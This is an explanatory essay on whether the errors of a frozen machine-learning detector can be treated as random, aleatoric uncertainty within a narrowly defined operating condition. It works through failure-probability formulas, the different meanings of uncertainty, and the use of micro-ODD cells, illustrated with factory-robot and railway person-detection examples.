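# Treating a machine-learning error as aleatoric uncertainty within a narrowly defined operating condition

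## What does it mean to treat a machine-learning error as chance?

Machine-learning models now detect obstacles ahead of trains, pedestrians in front of cars and workers beside industrial robots. All of these models make errors, and anyone who must show that the machine is safe has to decide how to classify those errors. The usual view is that an error reflects ignorance, because the model failed to learn something it could have learned. In safety engineering, an error may also be treated as a chance event with a probability, like the failure of a worn relay, but only within narrowly defined conditions.

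Suppose a robot arm stacks boxes in a factory cell. A camera covers the floor around the arm, and a neural network is trained to mark any person in the picture. If it marks someone inside the danger zone, the arm stops. A worker crouches beside a half-empty pallet to pick up a tool. The network doesn't mark the worker, so the arm keeps moving.

The miss can be correctly described as the result of either ignorance or chance, and the choice between them determines what an engineer can do with it. The developers had few pictures of crouching people, and with more of them the network would probably have found this one. It would also miss him again if shown the same picture, which does not look like chance. But nobody could have predicted that morning that this posture, this pallet and this camera angle would occur together at that moment. Someone with years of recordings could at most have said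 how often such things happen.

### The terms

Uncertainty is aleatoric (from the Latin for dice) when it comes from chance variation, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model could supply. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) ties this distinction to how an engineer chooses to describe the world. In its example of a universe with two planets, Newton's laws give a deterministic model, in which the starting positions and velocities determine every later position. Someone who only records, repeatedly, where the planets are arrives at a probabilistic model, in which the position at a given instant is a matter of chance. The paper defines aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible for a given choice of a probabilistic model", so a claim that an uncertainty is aleatoric is incomplete unless it names the model and the information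 that go with it.

The probabilistic model also has epistemic uncertainty, because we can only estimate its probabilities from a finite record, and each new observation improves the estimate. Gansch and Adee add ontological uncertainty, which arises when the model leaves out something relevant altogether, such as a third planet that nobody suspected.

Engineers use an older pair of terms, random and systematic, to classify failures. A random failure, such as a relay contact wearing out, happens at an unpredictable time and follows a probability distribution. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, such as a mistake in a specification, and recurs under the same circumstances until somebody changes the design or the process. These terms describe how a failure comes about, whereas "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe what someone does not know. Missing the worker is a systematic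 failure by this definition, and safety standards treat systematic failures differently from random ones.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of all operating conditions for which engineers design a system, including light, weather, places, speeds and objects. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls it a central concept in engineering AI systems that are safe by design. A micro-ODD (μODD) is one cell of a finely divided ODD, which engineers specify and test separately. For the robot, it might be a single bay under its ceiling lights, with people upright and within four metres. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the input that turns a weakness of the model into a wrong output, in this case the person crouching beside the pallet.

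A demand is one occasion on which the model must give a correct output, in this case one person's entry into the zone. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that the function fails on a randomly drawn demand:

PFD = Σ P(x) · e(x)

The sum runs over every input x that the operating condition allows. P(x) is the probability that a demand presents x, and e(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) equates the PFD with a quantity from learning theory, a classifier's expected error over the inputs it will meet in use, when each mistake counts as one. For a trained model that no longer changes, e(x) is fixed for every x, so the only chance is in which input a demand presents.

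All of this goes into a safety argument, also called a safety case. *Safe AI* (2022) quotes a common definition that describes it, in essence, as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim in that argument.

### The proposal and what it buys

The proposal is to freeze a trained model and define an operating condition so narrow that no identifiable part of it has a materially different error rate from the rest. Within that condition, the engineer models errors as random events with a single probability, estimated from tests on representative demands, instead of trying to predict which demands will produce errors. Outside it, the system does not rely on the model. Each error can still have a cause, because this "aleatoric treatment" is a choice about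 how to model the errors, and that choice can be good or bad.

An engineer who has a probability of failure can calculate how often the system will miss a person. Suppose that tests support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1% for the person detector, and that someone enters the zone once in every ten hours of operation. The detector then misses someone about once in 1,000 hours. If the engineer adds a laser scanner that fails on one demand in a thousand, and its failures are independent of the detector's, both miss the same person about once in a million hours. The engineer can compare that rate with a tolerable rate for the hazard and decide which component to spend money on.

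*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless trains, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate safety objective. Such a target makes sense only if someone can assign a probability to the model's errors. By contrast, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) reports that the car industry's functional-safety standard includes no explicit estimate of probability for conventional software. The standard assumes that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

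To treat a machine-learning error as aleatoric is to claim that, given the information that defines the operating condition, each demand in it has the same probability of error. This is a stronger claim than an average error rate, which any detector has over a year, even if its errors are highly predictable. Suppose one entry in fifty happens at dusk, and a detector misses one dusk entry in twenty and none at other times. It misses one entry in a thousand over the year, but that average is useless to someone who walks in at dusk, when the chance of a miss is one in twenty. Most of the work of justifying the aleatoric treatment goes into showing that the probability is the same for each demand.

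### A weakness and its exposure

In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) attribute a model's errors to the combination of insufficiencies in the model, which stem from epistemic uncertainty, and the occurrence of inputs that uncover them, which is subject to aleatoric uncertainty. In the robot cell, the network had recognized crouching bodies poorly since its training ended, and the chance event was that the worker crouched at that spot at that moment.

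On this account, more pictures of crouching people would repair the weakness, while a rule that keeps pallets out of the zone would make it show up less often without changing the network. Eilers and colleagues list restricting the operating environment among the measures engineers can take at design time, along with changing the learning technique or the training conditions. They add that, during operation, plausibility checks and redundant calculations can limit the harm from any remaining weaknesses.

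The account takes up one sentence in the introduction to a paper about reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error. The paper's method detects situations for which an agent had too little training, so it deals with epistemic uncertainty. The claim about aleatoric uncertainty is a plausible assumption that frames the work, but the experiments do not test it.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* seems at first to contradict this view. It divides a classifier's error into three parts. Approximation error arises because the chosen family of models does not contain the true function, and estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. The paper counts both as epistemic, meaning that they come from ignorance. It counts only the third part, the Bayes error, as aleatoric, because even the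 best possible classifier would make this error when the input does not determine the answer. Missing a worker wholly hidden behind the pallet would be a Bayes error, but missing a worker in plain view would be epistemic.

The two views differ mostly because they answer different questions. The division by source explains why the model is wrong about a given picture, while Eilers and colleagues explain why an error occurred on a given occasion. An engineer can hold that the network fails to detect crouching people entirely because of a lack of knowledge, and also that the next crouch will come at random. The paper notes that even the Bayes error is irreducible only with respect to training, and that better data collection can still reduce it. For example, a second camera behind the pallet would reduce it.

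An engineer who treats the error as chance may leave open which inputs fail, but must know how often failing inputs arrive and have good reason to think that the model does no worse in any part of the operating condition. These are still epistemic questions, but they have the advantage that tests can answer them, at least in part.

### From unknown to known probabilities

A distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 explains why engineers want to treat a machine-learning error as chance. Burton and Herd (2023) apply it to machine learning in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Under certainty, decision-makers know the consequences of every option. Under risk, they know the possible futures and their probabilities, so they can use statistics. Under uncertainty, they know the possible futures but not their probabilities. Burton and Herd see the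 role of safety assurance as making decisions under risk possible wherever certainty is impossible, and avoiding decisions under uncertainty.

If the manager of the robot cell knows only that the detector sometimes misses people, she can ban it or hope for the best, but she can't calculate whether a backup scanner would be enough. If she knows that it misses one entry in a hundred, she can compare that with the miss rate she is prepared to accept. Burton and Herd write this comparison as a condition on the system. They weight each permitted input by how often it occurs in the ODD, add up the weights of the inputs for which the output meets the safety requirement, and require the total, 1 − PFD in the notation above, to reach a threshold.

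They acknowledge that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. Their simple estimate, failures divided by samples, also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which may not be true. Calculating a failure rate therefore does not by itself turn a decision under uncertainty into a decision under risk.

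To show where such a number can go wrong, Burton and Herd borrow a hierarchy of four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The first is randomness in the thing itself, such as variation in where people walk. The second is the degree of belief that the evidence supports, for which a confidence interval is an important measure. The third is the completeness of the evidence, such as whether the tests included anyone who crouched. At the fourth, the engineer cannot even assume knowledge of the structure that produces the outcomes, perhaps because the factory will rearrange its shifts next month. A narrow confidence interval addresses only the second level. Dow's requirement for a measurable probability is strict, since "the range of possible outcomes must be known with certainty". The main attraction of a narrow condition is that a single bay in a factory might come close to meeting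 this requirement, while a city street hardly will.

### Who has proposed it

The parts of this proposal come from works by different authors, and several of these works use error rates or micro-ODDs without calling any error aleatoric.

Kaindl and Kramer come closest to the whole of it, although they never use the word "aleatoric". They propose to train a classifier, estimate its error probability in controlled experiments and compute an upper bound on its true error, going back for more training data if the bound is too high. The bound has the form

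true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ)

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where H is the family of models under consideration and D the training data. The result then feeds into the probability of a hazard, as a hardware failure rate would. They also conjecture that the operating situation could play the part that temperature plays for hardware, which has different failure probabilities at different temperatures. That is the idea of a separate error probability for each condition, in a single sentence and without a test. They call their work a vision paper, and they concede that bounds for deep networks still differed from the measured errors by orders of magnitude.

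Eilers and colleagues call the occurrence of error-exposing inputs aleatoric, but they do not assign a failure probability within a narrow condition. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, had already described triggering inputs that uncover insufficiencies, and had used the measured failure rate as a proxy for the PFD. He cautions that failures are not equally probable for every input, given what engineers know about how these models fail. If they were, tests on a sufficiently large part of the input space would give a suitable estimate. Burton also co-wrote the two 2023 papers, and all three papers come from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent endorsements would be.

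The philosophical justification for treating such an error as chance comes from Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch and hold that an engineer may choose a probabilistic model for a deterministic system. They recommend restricting the ODD to prevent uncertainty, not to turn ignorance into chance. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an industrial working group on certification, calls learning-based algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical software essentially deterministic. This broad contrast between two technologies does not justify assigning a probability to a particular detector's errors in a particular place.

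The micro-ODD has a separate history. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) divides a vehicle's ODD into such cells to confine formal proofs of safety to regions where the relevant parameters have known bounds. Thomas and Conrad credit the concept to a later paper, by Schleiss and colleagues in 2022, and value it because each cell gives developers a detailed requirement that they can verify. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, use micro-ODDs to test an automated shunting locomotive in simulation, with cubes as obstacles, and mark each of 56 runs as a pass or a fail. They assign no error probabilities. The obstacle detector, a conventional clustering algorithm, missed large cubes under its default settings. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track, because its digital map described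 1.5 kilometres of line with only 27 points. Better settings and a better map could remove these faults, so it would have been too early to assign them a probability.

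## How can the errors of a fixed, deterministic model be random?

The obvious objection to treating a network's errors as random is that a deployed network is deterministic. Once training ends and the developers freeze the weights, the network performs the same calculation on every input. If it misses the worker crouching beside the pallet once, it will miss the worker every time it is given that same picture. By contrast, two relays from the same batch wear out at different times even when they are switched equally often.

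Training involves chance, because a different sample of training pictures would have produced a slightly different network. That source of chance is gone by the time the network runs in the robot cell. Delseny and colleagues argue that all machine-learning modelling is "stochastic by nature" and therefore subject to random errors, but the randomness they describe lies in the learning, and their white paper covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. Their argument therefore doesn't explain how the errors of a fixed network can be random.

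Hardware can introduce some real randomness. A stray particle can flip a bit in a memory chip, which Delseny and colleagues give as an example of a random error. Kaindl and Kramer add that the computer running the network may fail, and that engineers have to count this separately. Neither kind of failure depends on what the network learned, so neither helps explain the error with the crouching worker.

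### A fixed set of failing inputs

Ordinary software raises the same difficulty. A program with a bug gives the same wrong answer to the same input every time, yet engineers have long estimated the probability that such a program will fail. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply this method to machine learning. They note that it is established practice for conventional systems and that industry standards support it.

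The method separates the program from its use. The program fails on a certain set of inputs, and this set stays the same until somebody changes the program. The operational profile is a probability distribution that describes how often each input occurs in use. A failure occurs when an input drawn at random from this profile belongs to the failing set.

Dong and colleagues work through a small example, a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which the failing set can be drawn. The inputs are points in a square, each with one of two labels, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. Contestants train a classifier and then must give an upper bound on the probability that it will misclassify the next random point. A classifier might place the border between red and green slightly wrong, so that a thin strip covering 2% of the square always gets the wrong label. If the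 points are spread evenly over the square, 2% of them land in the strip. If they are concentrated near the border, perhaps 10% do, although the classifier is the same.

The failing set has the same role for camera pictures, but nobody can draw it. A picture has perhaps a million pixels, and the failing set may contain most pictures of people crouching beside pallets, along with scattered others that have no common description. Dong and colleagues write that machine learning increases "apparent non-determinism". The non-determinism is only apparent because the model is deterministic, but its outcome looks random to someone who knows neither the failing set nor the next input.

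They define the error probability as a limiting relative frequency. If someone kept drawing inputs independently from the profile forever, the share that the classifier got wrong would converge to this probability. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers work, reports that most of the literature ties aleatoric uncertainty to repeating the same experiment many times. Much of the disagreement about frozen networks is about what counts as the same experiment. The repetition that matters to a safety engineer is another person walking into the same bay under the same stated circumstances, and the result varies across such repetitions even though it never varies when the network is shown the same picture again.

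The reply works only if the inputs arrive by something like chance. Someone who has found a failing picture and wants to cause an accident can present it at will, and the ordinary profile then doesn't predict what will happen. The same problem can arise without malice, as when a worker whose job is to kneel at the same pallet at seven every morning presents a failing input on schedule. The reply also assumes that each demand is independent of the last, which needs a separate argument.

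### The error probability in a condition

For a frozen network and an operating condition c, the error probability is the PFD restricted to demands in c:

p(c) = P( M(X) ≠ Y | c ) = Σ P(x | c) · e(x)

The symbols have these meanings:

- c is the operating condition, for instance one bay of the factory with its ceiling lights on.
- X is what the sensors deliver during one demand drawn at random from c, and x is one particular value of it. A person's entry takes several seconds, so X is a sequence of pictures and not a single one.
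- M is the frozen network together with any fixed rule that turns its outputs into a decision, and M(X) is that decision.
- Y is the correct answer. In the robot cell a demand is a person's entry into the zone, so Y is always "person present".
- P(x | c) is the operational profile restricted to c and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.
- e(x) is 1 if the decision for x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

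When the same input can require different answers on different occasions, e(x) becomes the fraction of those occasions on which the decision is wrong.

Dong and colleagues use almost the same expression. They restrict the operational profile to a region of the input space, add up the inputs in it that the model labels correctly, and call the result the conditional reliability in that region, which is 1 − p(c) in the notation used here. Each of their regions is tiny, holding one picture and slightly altered copies of it. The algebra works for a region of any size, so it also applies to an operating condition, which is much larger and which people define in words.

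The error probability p(c) depends on both the network and the stream of demands it receives. Suppose that the network misses everyone who crouches beside a pallet and nobody else. On the day shift, one entry in a hundred involves such a crouch. On the night shift, when workers restock the pallets, one entry in twenty does. The error probability is therefore 1% by day and 5% by night, although the network's weights are the same. A supplier who quotes an error probability for a network without describing the demands has given incomplete information.

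### What retraining could remove

The reply so far shows that a fixed network can have an error probability, but not that the uncertainty is aleatoric in the usual machine-learning sense, which means that nothing can reduce it. The uncertainty in the case of the missed crouch looks very reducible.

The split of a classifier's error into estimation, approximation and Bayes error, of which *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* counts only the last as aleatoric, makes the difficulty precise. Let G(M) be the error rate of the trained network M over the inputs it meets in use. Let G(N) be the lowest rate that any network of the same architecture could reach with other weights, and G* the lowest rate that any classifier at all could reach. Then

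G(M) = [G(M) − G(N)] + [G(N) − G*] + G*

The first bracket is the estimation error, which better training reduces, and the second is the approximation error, which a better architecture reduces. G* is the Bayes error. The terms cancel, so the equation always holds.

Suppose the detector is wrong on 1.0% of inputs, the best weights for its architecture would be wrong on 0.3%, and the best possible classifier using the same camera would be wrong on 0.1%. These rates must count false alarms as well as misses, since a detector that always reported a person would never miss anyone. The estimation error is then 0.7 percentage points, the approximation error 0.2 and the Bayes error 0.1. Only the Bayes error, a tenth of the total, is aleatoric on this split, but the aleatoric treatment counts the whole 1.0% as chance.

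Even that tenth disappears when the right answer is plain from the picture. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, discuss an idealised form of learning in which each input has exactly one correct output and the training data contain no mistakes. All of the uncertainty is then epistemic, because the learner lacks only knowledge of the right rule. A worker crouching in full view of a good camera comes close to this case. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) follows current usage in defining aleatoric uncertainty as variability "that no amount of further training could remove". The missed crouch does not meet this definition, because further training could remove the error.

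Although this is partly a disagreement about a word, the choice of word can do harm. Dong and colleagues list a principle from British law that the risk remaining after all safety measures must be as low as reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort of reducing it further. If an engineer calls the 1.0% "irreducible", a reviewer may never ask whether three weeks of photographing crouching people would bring it down to 0.5%.

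The engineer also cannot tell in advance how much of the error retraining would remove. Delseny and colleagues call the gap between a model's error rate and the Bayes error the excess risk, and they point out that it is unknown in practice because computing it would require the exact distribution of inputs and answers. Tests estimate only the total error rate, so the only sure way to find out is to retrain the model.

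### Irreducible relative to what?

Defenders of the treatment can reply, in line with Gansch and Adee's definition, that no uncertainty is irreducible in itself. The standard source for this view, from structural and reliability engineering, is *Aleatory or epistemic?* by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009). They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a more refined model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Their test depends on what the modeller can do, not on whether the world contains real chance. They hold, in words that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, that the two terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and that an uncertainty may be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another.

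"Model" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. According to *Machine Learning*, researchers in the field usually use the word for the trained model. A model of analysis, by contrast, is the engineer's description of how errors come about, and the trained network is only one of the things it describes.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which the uncertainty changes from aleatoric to epistemic. Two classes of objects overlap when the learner sees only one feature of each object. Even the best rule must guess in the overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes. This removes the aleatoric uncertainty but increases the epistemic uncertainty, because a rule for two features is harder to fit and needs more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind is absolute and that both depend on the setting, meaning the inputs,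 the possible outputs, the family of rules under consideration and the probability distribution. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) takes the same view.

The aleatoric treatment reverses this example. In the developers' setting, the input is a picture and the output is "person" or "no person". In the safety engineer's setting, the input is only the fact that a demand lies in condition c, and the output is "error" or "no error". The best possible prediction from that input is the probability p(c), and the remaining uncertainty about the next demand is aleatoric by Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition. Removing a feature, here the entire picture, has turned epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty.

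I think this argument is legitimate, but it needs a limit, because anyone can make any uncertainty aleatoric by discarding enough information. An engineer who ignores the time can call the dusk detector's misses random, although they all occur in the same part of the day. The best reason available for stopping at c, and not at something coarser, is that c should include everything the system or its operators could know and act on before they rely on the output. The time of day belongs in c because a clock can provide it. In the robot cell, nothing can distinguish the pictures the network will get wrong from those it will get right. If something could, the engineer would build it in and use it to stop the arm.

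Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test is also a reason not to treat the error as aleatory during development. A developer who can order more pictures foresees a way to reduce the error, so for her it is epistemic. For the factory, which has bought a frozen network and cannot retrain it, the same error is aleatory. The classification therefore depends on who makes it and when. That is acceptable as long as whoever writes the safety argument states whose classification it uses, but a manufacturer cannot cite its own decision to stop training as evidence that further training was impossible.

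Recent critics want to drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities. In its account, the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined only once one specifies a loss function (a measure of how bad each mistake is), a learning method, and a policy for collecting data. The irreducible part is the uncertainty one expects to remain after collecting unlimited data under that policy.

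Their definition fits the robot cell well. Suppose an engineer wants to predict whether the next demand in c will produce an error. With squared error as the loss, the uncertainty in her prediction equals its variance, which is p(1 − p) for an event of probability p. If she knows nothing about the network, she might start at p = 0.5, with a variance of 0.25. Her policy is to run tests in c and record only passes and failures, and her learning method is to estimate the error rate. If the true rate is 1%, her prediction approaches 0.01 as the number of tests grows, and the variance approaches 0.0099. That 0.0099 is the irreducible part of her initial uncertainty, and the other 0.2401 is reducible. If she also records the pictures, learns exactly which ones fail, and looks at the next picture before she predicts, the irreducible part drops to zero, even though the network and its errors are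 the same.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would rather play down the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice, since nobody has unlimited data. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that popular definitions of the terms "directly contradict each other" and proposes a spectrum of uncertainties instead. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports similar calls. These critics are mostly concerned with methods that try to divide up a network's uncertainty about a single prediction, rather than with failure rates over many demands, so their work doesn't refute the aleatoric treatment.

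Whether the label matters depends on the decision. A report by PNNL, an American national laboratory, describes the same problem in nuclear risk analysis, where the underlying model is deterministic and it is hard to judge which uncertain inputs to call aleatory. The report mentions a common opinion that this ambiguity is unimportant if it doesn't affect the insights needed for a decision, and aims to test this by changing the categories and checking whether the insights change. In the robot cell, the label doesn't affect the decision about whether the arm is safe enough to run tomorrow with a backup scanner, because that depends on the error rate. But the label could mislead a decision about whether to pay for another round of training, which depends on how much of the error rate can be removed.

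### Label noise, error frequency and doubt about the frequency

People have called three different quantities the uncertainty of a model, and giving each its own name would clear up much of the confusion.

| Quantity | Example in the robot cell | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise: variation in the correct answer for the same input | A worker hidden behind a full pallet gives the same picture as an empty floor | A second camera |
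| Error frequency: the share of demands in c on which the network is wrong, p(c) | The network misses one entry in a hundred | Retraining, or fewer crouches in the zone |
| Uncertainty about that frequency | The true rate might be 0.5% or 2% | More tests |

In machine-learning papers, "aleatoric" usually refers to label noise. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* gives the example of an image that different people label differently. The aleatoric treatment applies the word to the error frequency. The two can differ greatly, since a network that misses every crouching worker in plain view may have a high error frequency with no label noise. They coincide only for a perfect classifier, whose only mistakes are those that the input makes unavoidable.

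The network's own confidence score does not directly measure any of these three quantities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that trained image classifiers often fail on particular pictures with high confidence, and give the example of a network that predicts "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise warn that a model's own uncertainty does not reliably show whether to trust it, and that people need outside evidence. For p(c), that evidence comes from tests with known correct answers.

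The error frequency is also an average, even inside a narrow condition. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a medical test is in her own case rather than on average. p(c) supports only a guarantee that holds on average over inputs, which is weaker than one that holds for every input. Given the exact image of the worker at the pallet, including his posture, the chance of a miss was 100%. The 1% figure described the next entry into the bay before anyone knew who would enter or how.

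Uncertainty about the frequency is epistemic on every account in this debate, including the aleatoric treatment. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) describes aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty about what a random sample from a probability distribution will be, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which distribution is the relevant one. If the rate is 1%, whether the next entry produces a miss is a matter of chance. An engineer who doesn't know whether the rate is 1% or 3% has epistemic uncertainty.

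This ignorance is easy to overlook because it does not change the probability of an error on a single demand. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias is equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both, and the difference only appears over a series of tosses. Suppose that one engineer knows her detector's miss rate is 1%, while another thinks his is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. Both should expect a miss on the next entry with probability 1%. Over a thousand entries, however, the first detector will usually miss between four and sixteen people, while the second will miss about one or about nineteen. If a hundred factories install copies of the second detector and use them in the same way, they will all have the lower rate or all have the higher one, so running more copies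 does not average out the uncertainty. Any calculation that uses the rate therefore has to include the range of values it might take.

A developer who retrains a network to lower its error frequency also raises the uncertainty about that frequency until someone tests the new version. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that someone can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses only if nobody swaps the coin partway through. Retraining is like swapping the coin, because the new network has a new failing set, which is probably smaller but may include pictures that the old network handled correctly. The old test results were evidence about the old set, so they don't establish the new network's error frequency.

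## What does narrowing the operating condition change?

A frozen network fails on a fixed set of inputs, and some conditions make a demand much more likely to produce one of them. Rain on the lens blurs a person's outline, and darkness removes most of the contrast. An engineer who records light and weather can therefore partly predict which demands will fail, and predictable errors are poorly suited to being treated as random.

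Narrowing the operating condition holds factors such as light and weather fixed. If every demand takes place in dry daylight, they can't explain why the network missed one person and found the next. The remaining misses depend on things nobody recorded, such as a posture, a shadow or the colour of a coat. Someone who knows only the recorded factors can then do no better than predict the same probability of a miss for every demand.

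*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) explains why some unrecorded variation always remains. People describe an ODD in terms of intersections, weather and traffic signs, while a network receives pixels. A more detailed description could add illumination, colour and texture, but at the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property that matters. They suggest recording data in varied real situations, rather than on a test track, so that the data include a random sample of the unspecified details.

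Treating the error as aleatoric depends on collecting test data at random within the operating condition. If a test team always films the same three colleagues in orange vests, clothing doesn't vary in the tests as it will in service. The measured error rate then applies only to people in orange vests, even if the team has carefully fixed the light and the weather.

### A rate that depends on the mix

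Suppose a network looks for people on the track ahead of a train, and its demands come from two conditions.

| Condition | Share of demands | Miss rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 8% | 0.80% |
| Both together | 100% | 0.98% | 0.98% |

The pooled rate of 0.98% is a correct average for this mix. If the operator moves more traffic into winter nights, so that rainy nights make up 30% of demands, the rate becomes 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 8% = 2.54%. The network misses people more than two and a half times as often, although neither the network nor its miss rate in each condition has changed.

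The size of the change follows from a short formula:

p′ − p = (w′ − w)(r₁ − r₀)

Here p and p′ are the pooled rates before and after the change, w and w′ are the shares of rainy nights, r₁ is the miss rate on rainy nights and r₀ is the miss rate in dry daylight. In the example, the shares differ by 0.20 and the miss rates by 7.8 percentage points, so the pooled rate rises by 1.56 points. If the two miss rates were equal, the second bracket would be zero and no change in the mix could affect the pooled rate. A homogeneous condition is useful in practice because its rate, unlike a pooled rate, remains valid when the mix changes.

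The rates don't have to be equal. If the network misses 0.18% of people in the morning and 0.22% in the afternoon, its overall rate stays between those two figures whatever the timetable. An engineer can ignore the difference when showing that the rate is below 0.5%, but not when the limit is 0.2%.

The mix in the test set matters for the same reason. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either test would give this figure if its results for cats and dogs were weighted by the real proportions.

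The train operator now restricts the network to dry daylight. The miss rate drops to 0.2%, and the share of rainy nights no longer matters. Some months later, an engineer reviews the recorded misses and notices that many show a person in the deep shadow of a bridge. Only 1% of the dry-daylight demands are of this kind, but the network misses 15% of them. These misses account for 0.15 of the 0.2 percentage points, or three quarters of the remaining errors. In the other 99% of demands, the network misses about one person in 2,000, so a person in the shadow of a bridge is about 300 times as likely to go undetected.

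The 0.2% was therefore another pooled rate. If the operator opens a line with more bridges, where 5% of people on the track are in deep shadow, the miss rate in dry daylight rises to about 0.8%, even though every demand still meets the condition as the operator wrote it.

The mix can also change without a decision by the railway. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which were missing from many training sets when they appeared on the roads, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The scooters' arrival changed the demands within a condition such as "city street, dry, daylight" without changing its definition.

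### Dividing the domain into cells

A railway that has to run all year can't exclude rainy nights from its ODD, but it can divide the ODD into cells, measure the miss rate in each, and combine the rates according to how often each cell occurs. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (Schleiß, Hagiwara et al., 2022) uses the micro-ODD in this way.

One verification strategy derives quantitative performance targets for the individual deep-learning components of a perception system from the acceptable risk of the whole system. To verify these targets, it divides the possible inputs into areas along the dimensions of a fine-grained operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can't test every area completely, so the strategy distributes the test effort according to each area's risk. It also addresses how much test coverage and how much confidence in the results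 an engineer needs, and relates both to safety integrity levels.

In the train example, suppose the risk analysis permits an overall miss rate of 0.5%. The team could set a target of 0.2% for dry daylight and 3.2% for rainy nights, because 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3.2% = 0.5%. The network just meets the daylight target, but its 8% miss rate on rainy nights is far above the 3.2% target. With only the pooled rate of 0.98%, the team would have known that the network was inadequate, but not in which condition.

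If all misses are equally harmful, rainy nights account for 64% of the misses that the targets permit. A team that distributes its tests by risk would therefore run 64% of them on rainy nights, although only 10% of demands occur then. The network would miss about 5.2% of people across all these tests, but that figure does not apply to any actual railway. The team has to weight each cell's result by that cell's share of real demands before comparing the total with 0.5%.

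To do this, the team must know how often each cell occurs, which is harder than knowing how often it rains. Suppose it rains during 20% of demands and 30% of demands occur at night. If rain and darkness were independent, 6% of demands would occur on rainy nights, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 20%. In Wiesbrock's method for calculating these probabilities, the modeller describes the objects and conditions in the ODD in an ontology, which is a formal catalogue of things, their properties and their relations. The modeller then states how often each factor's values occur and how the factor depends on others, as temperature depends on the season. An algorithm uses these statements to calculate the probability of every combination, so nobody has to fill in a large table by hand.

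Thomas and Conrad describe two checks for each cell. Developers first confirm that the training data represent the cell properly, then that the network performs well in it. A problem found in the first check can explain a failure in the second, since a network trained on few rainy nights will probably do badly on them. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that when a model does not perform well enough at night or in snow, developers usually select more samples from those conditions. At this stage, the errors in a weak cell still count as epistemic.

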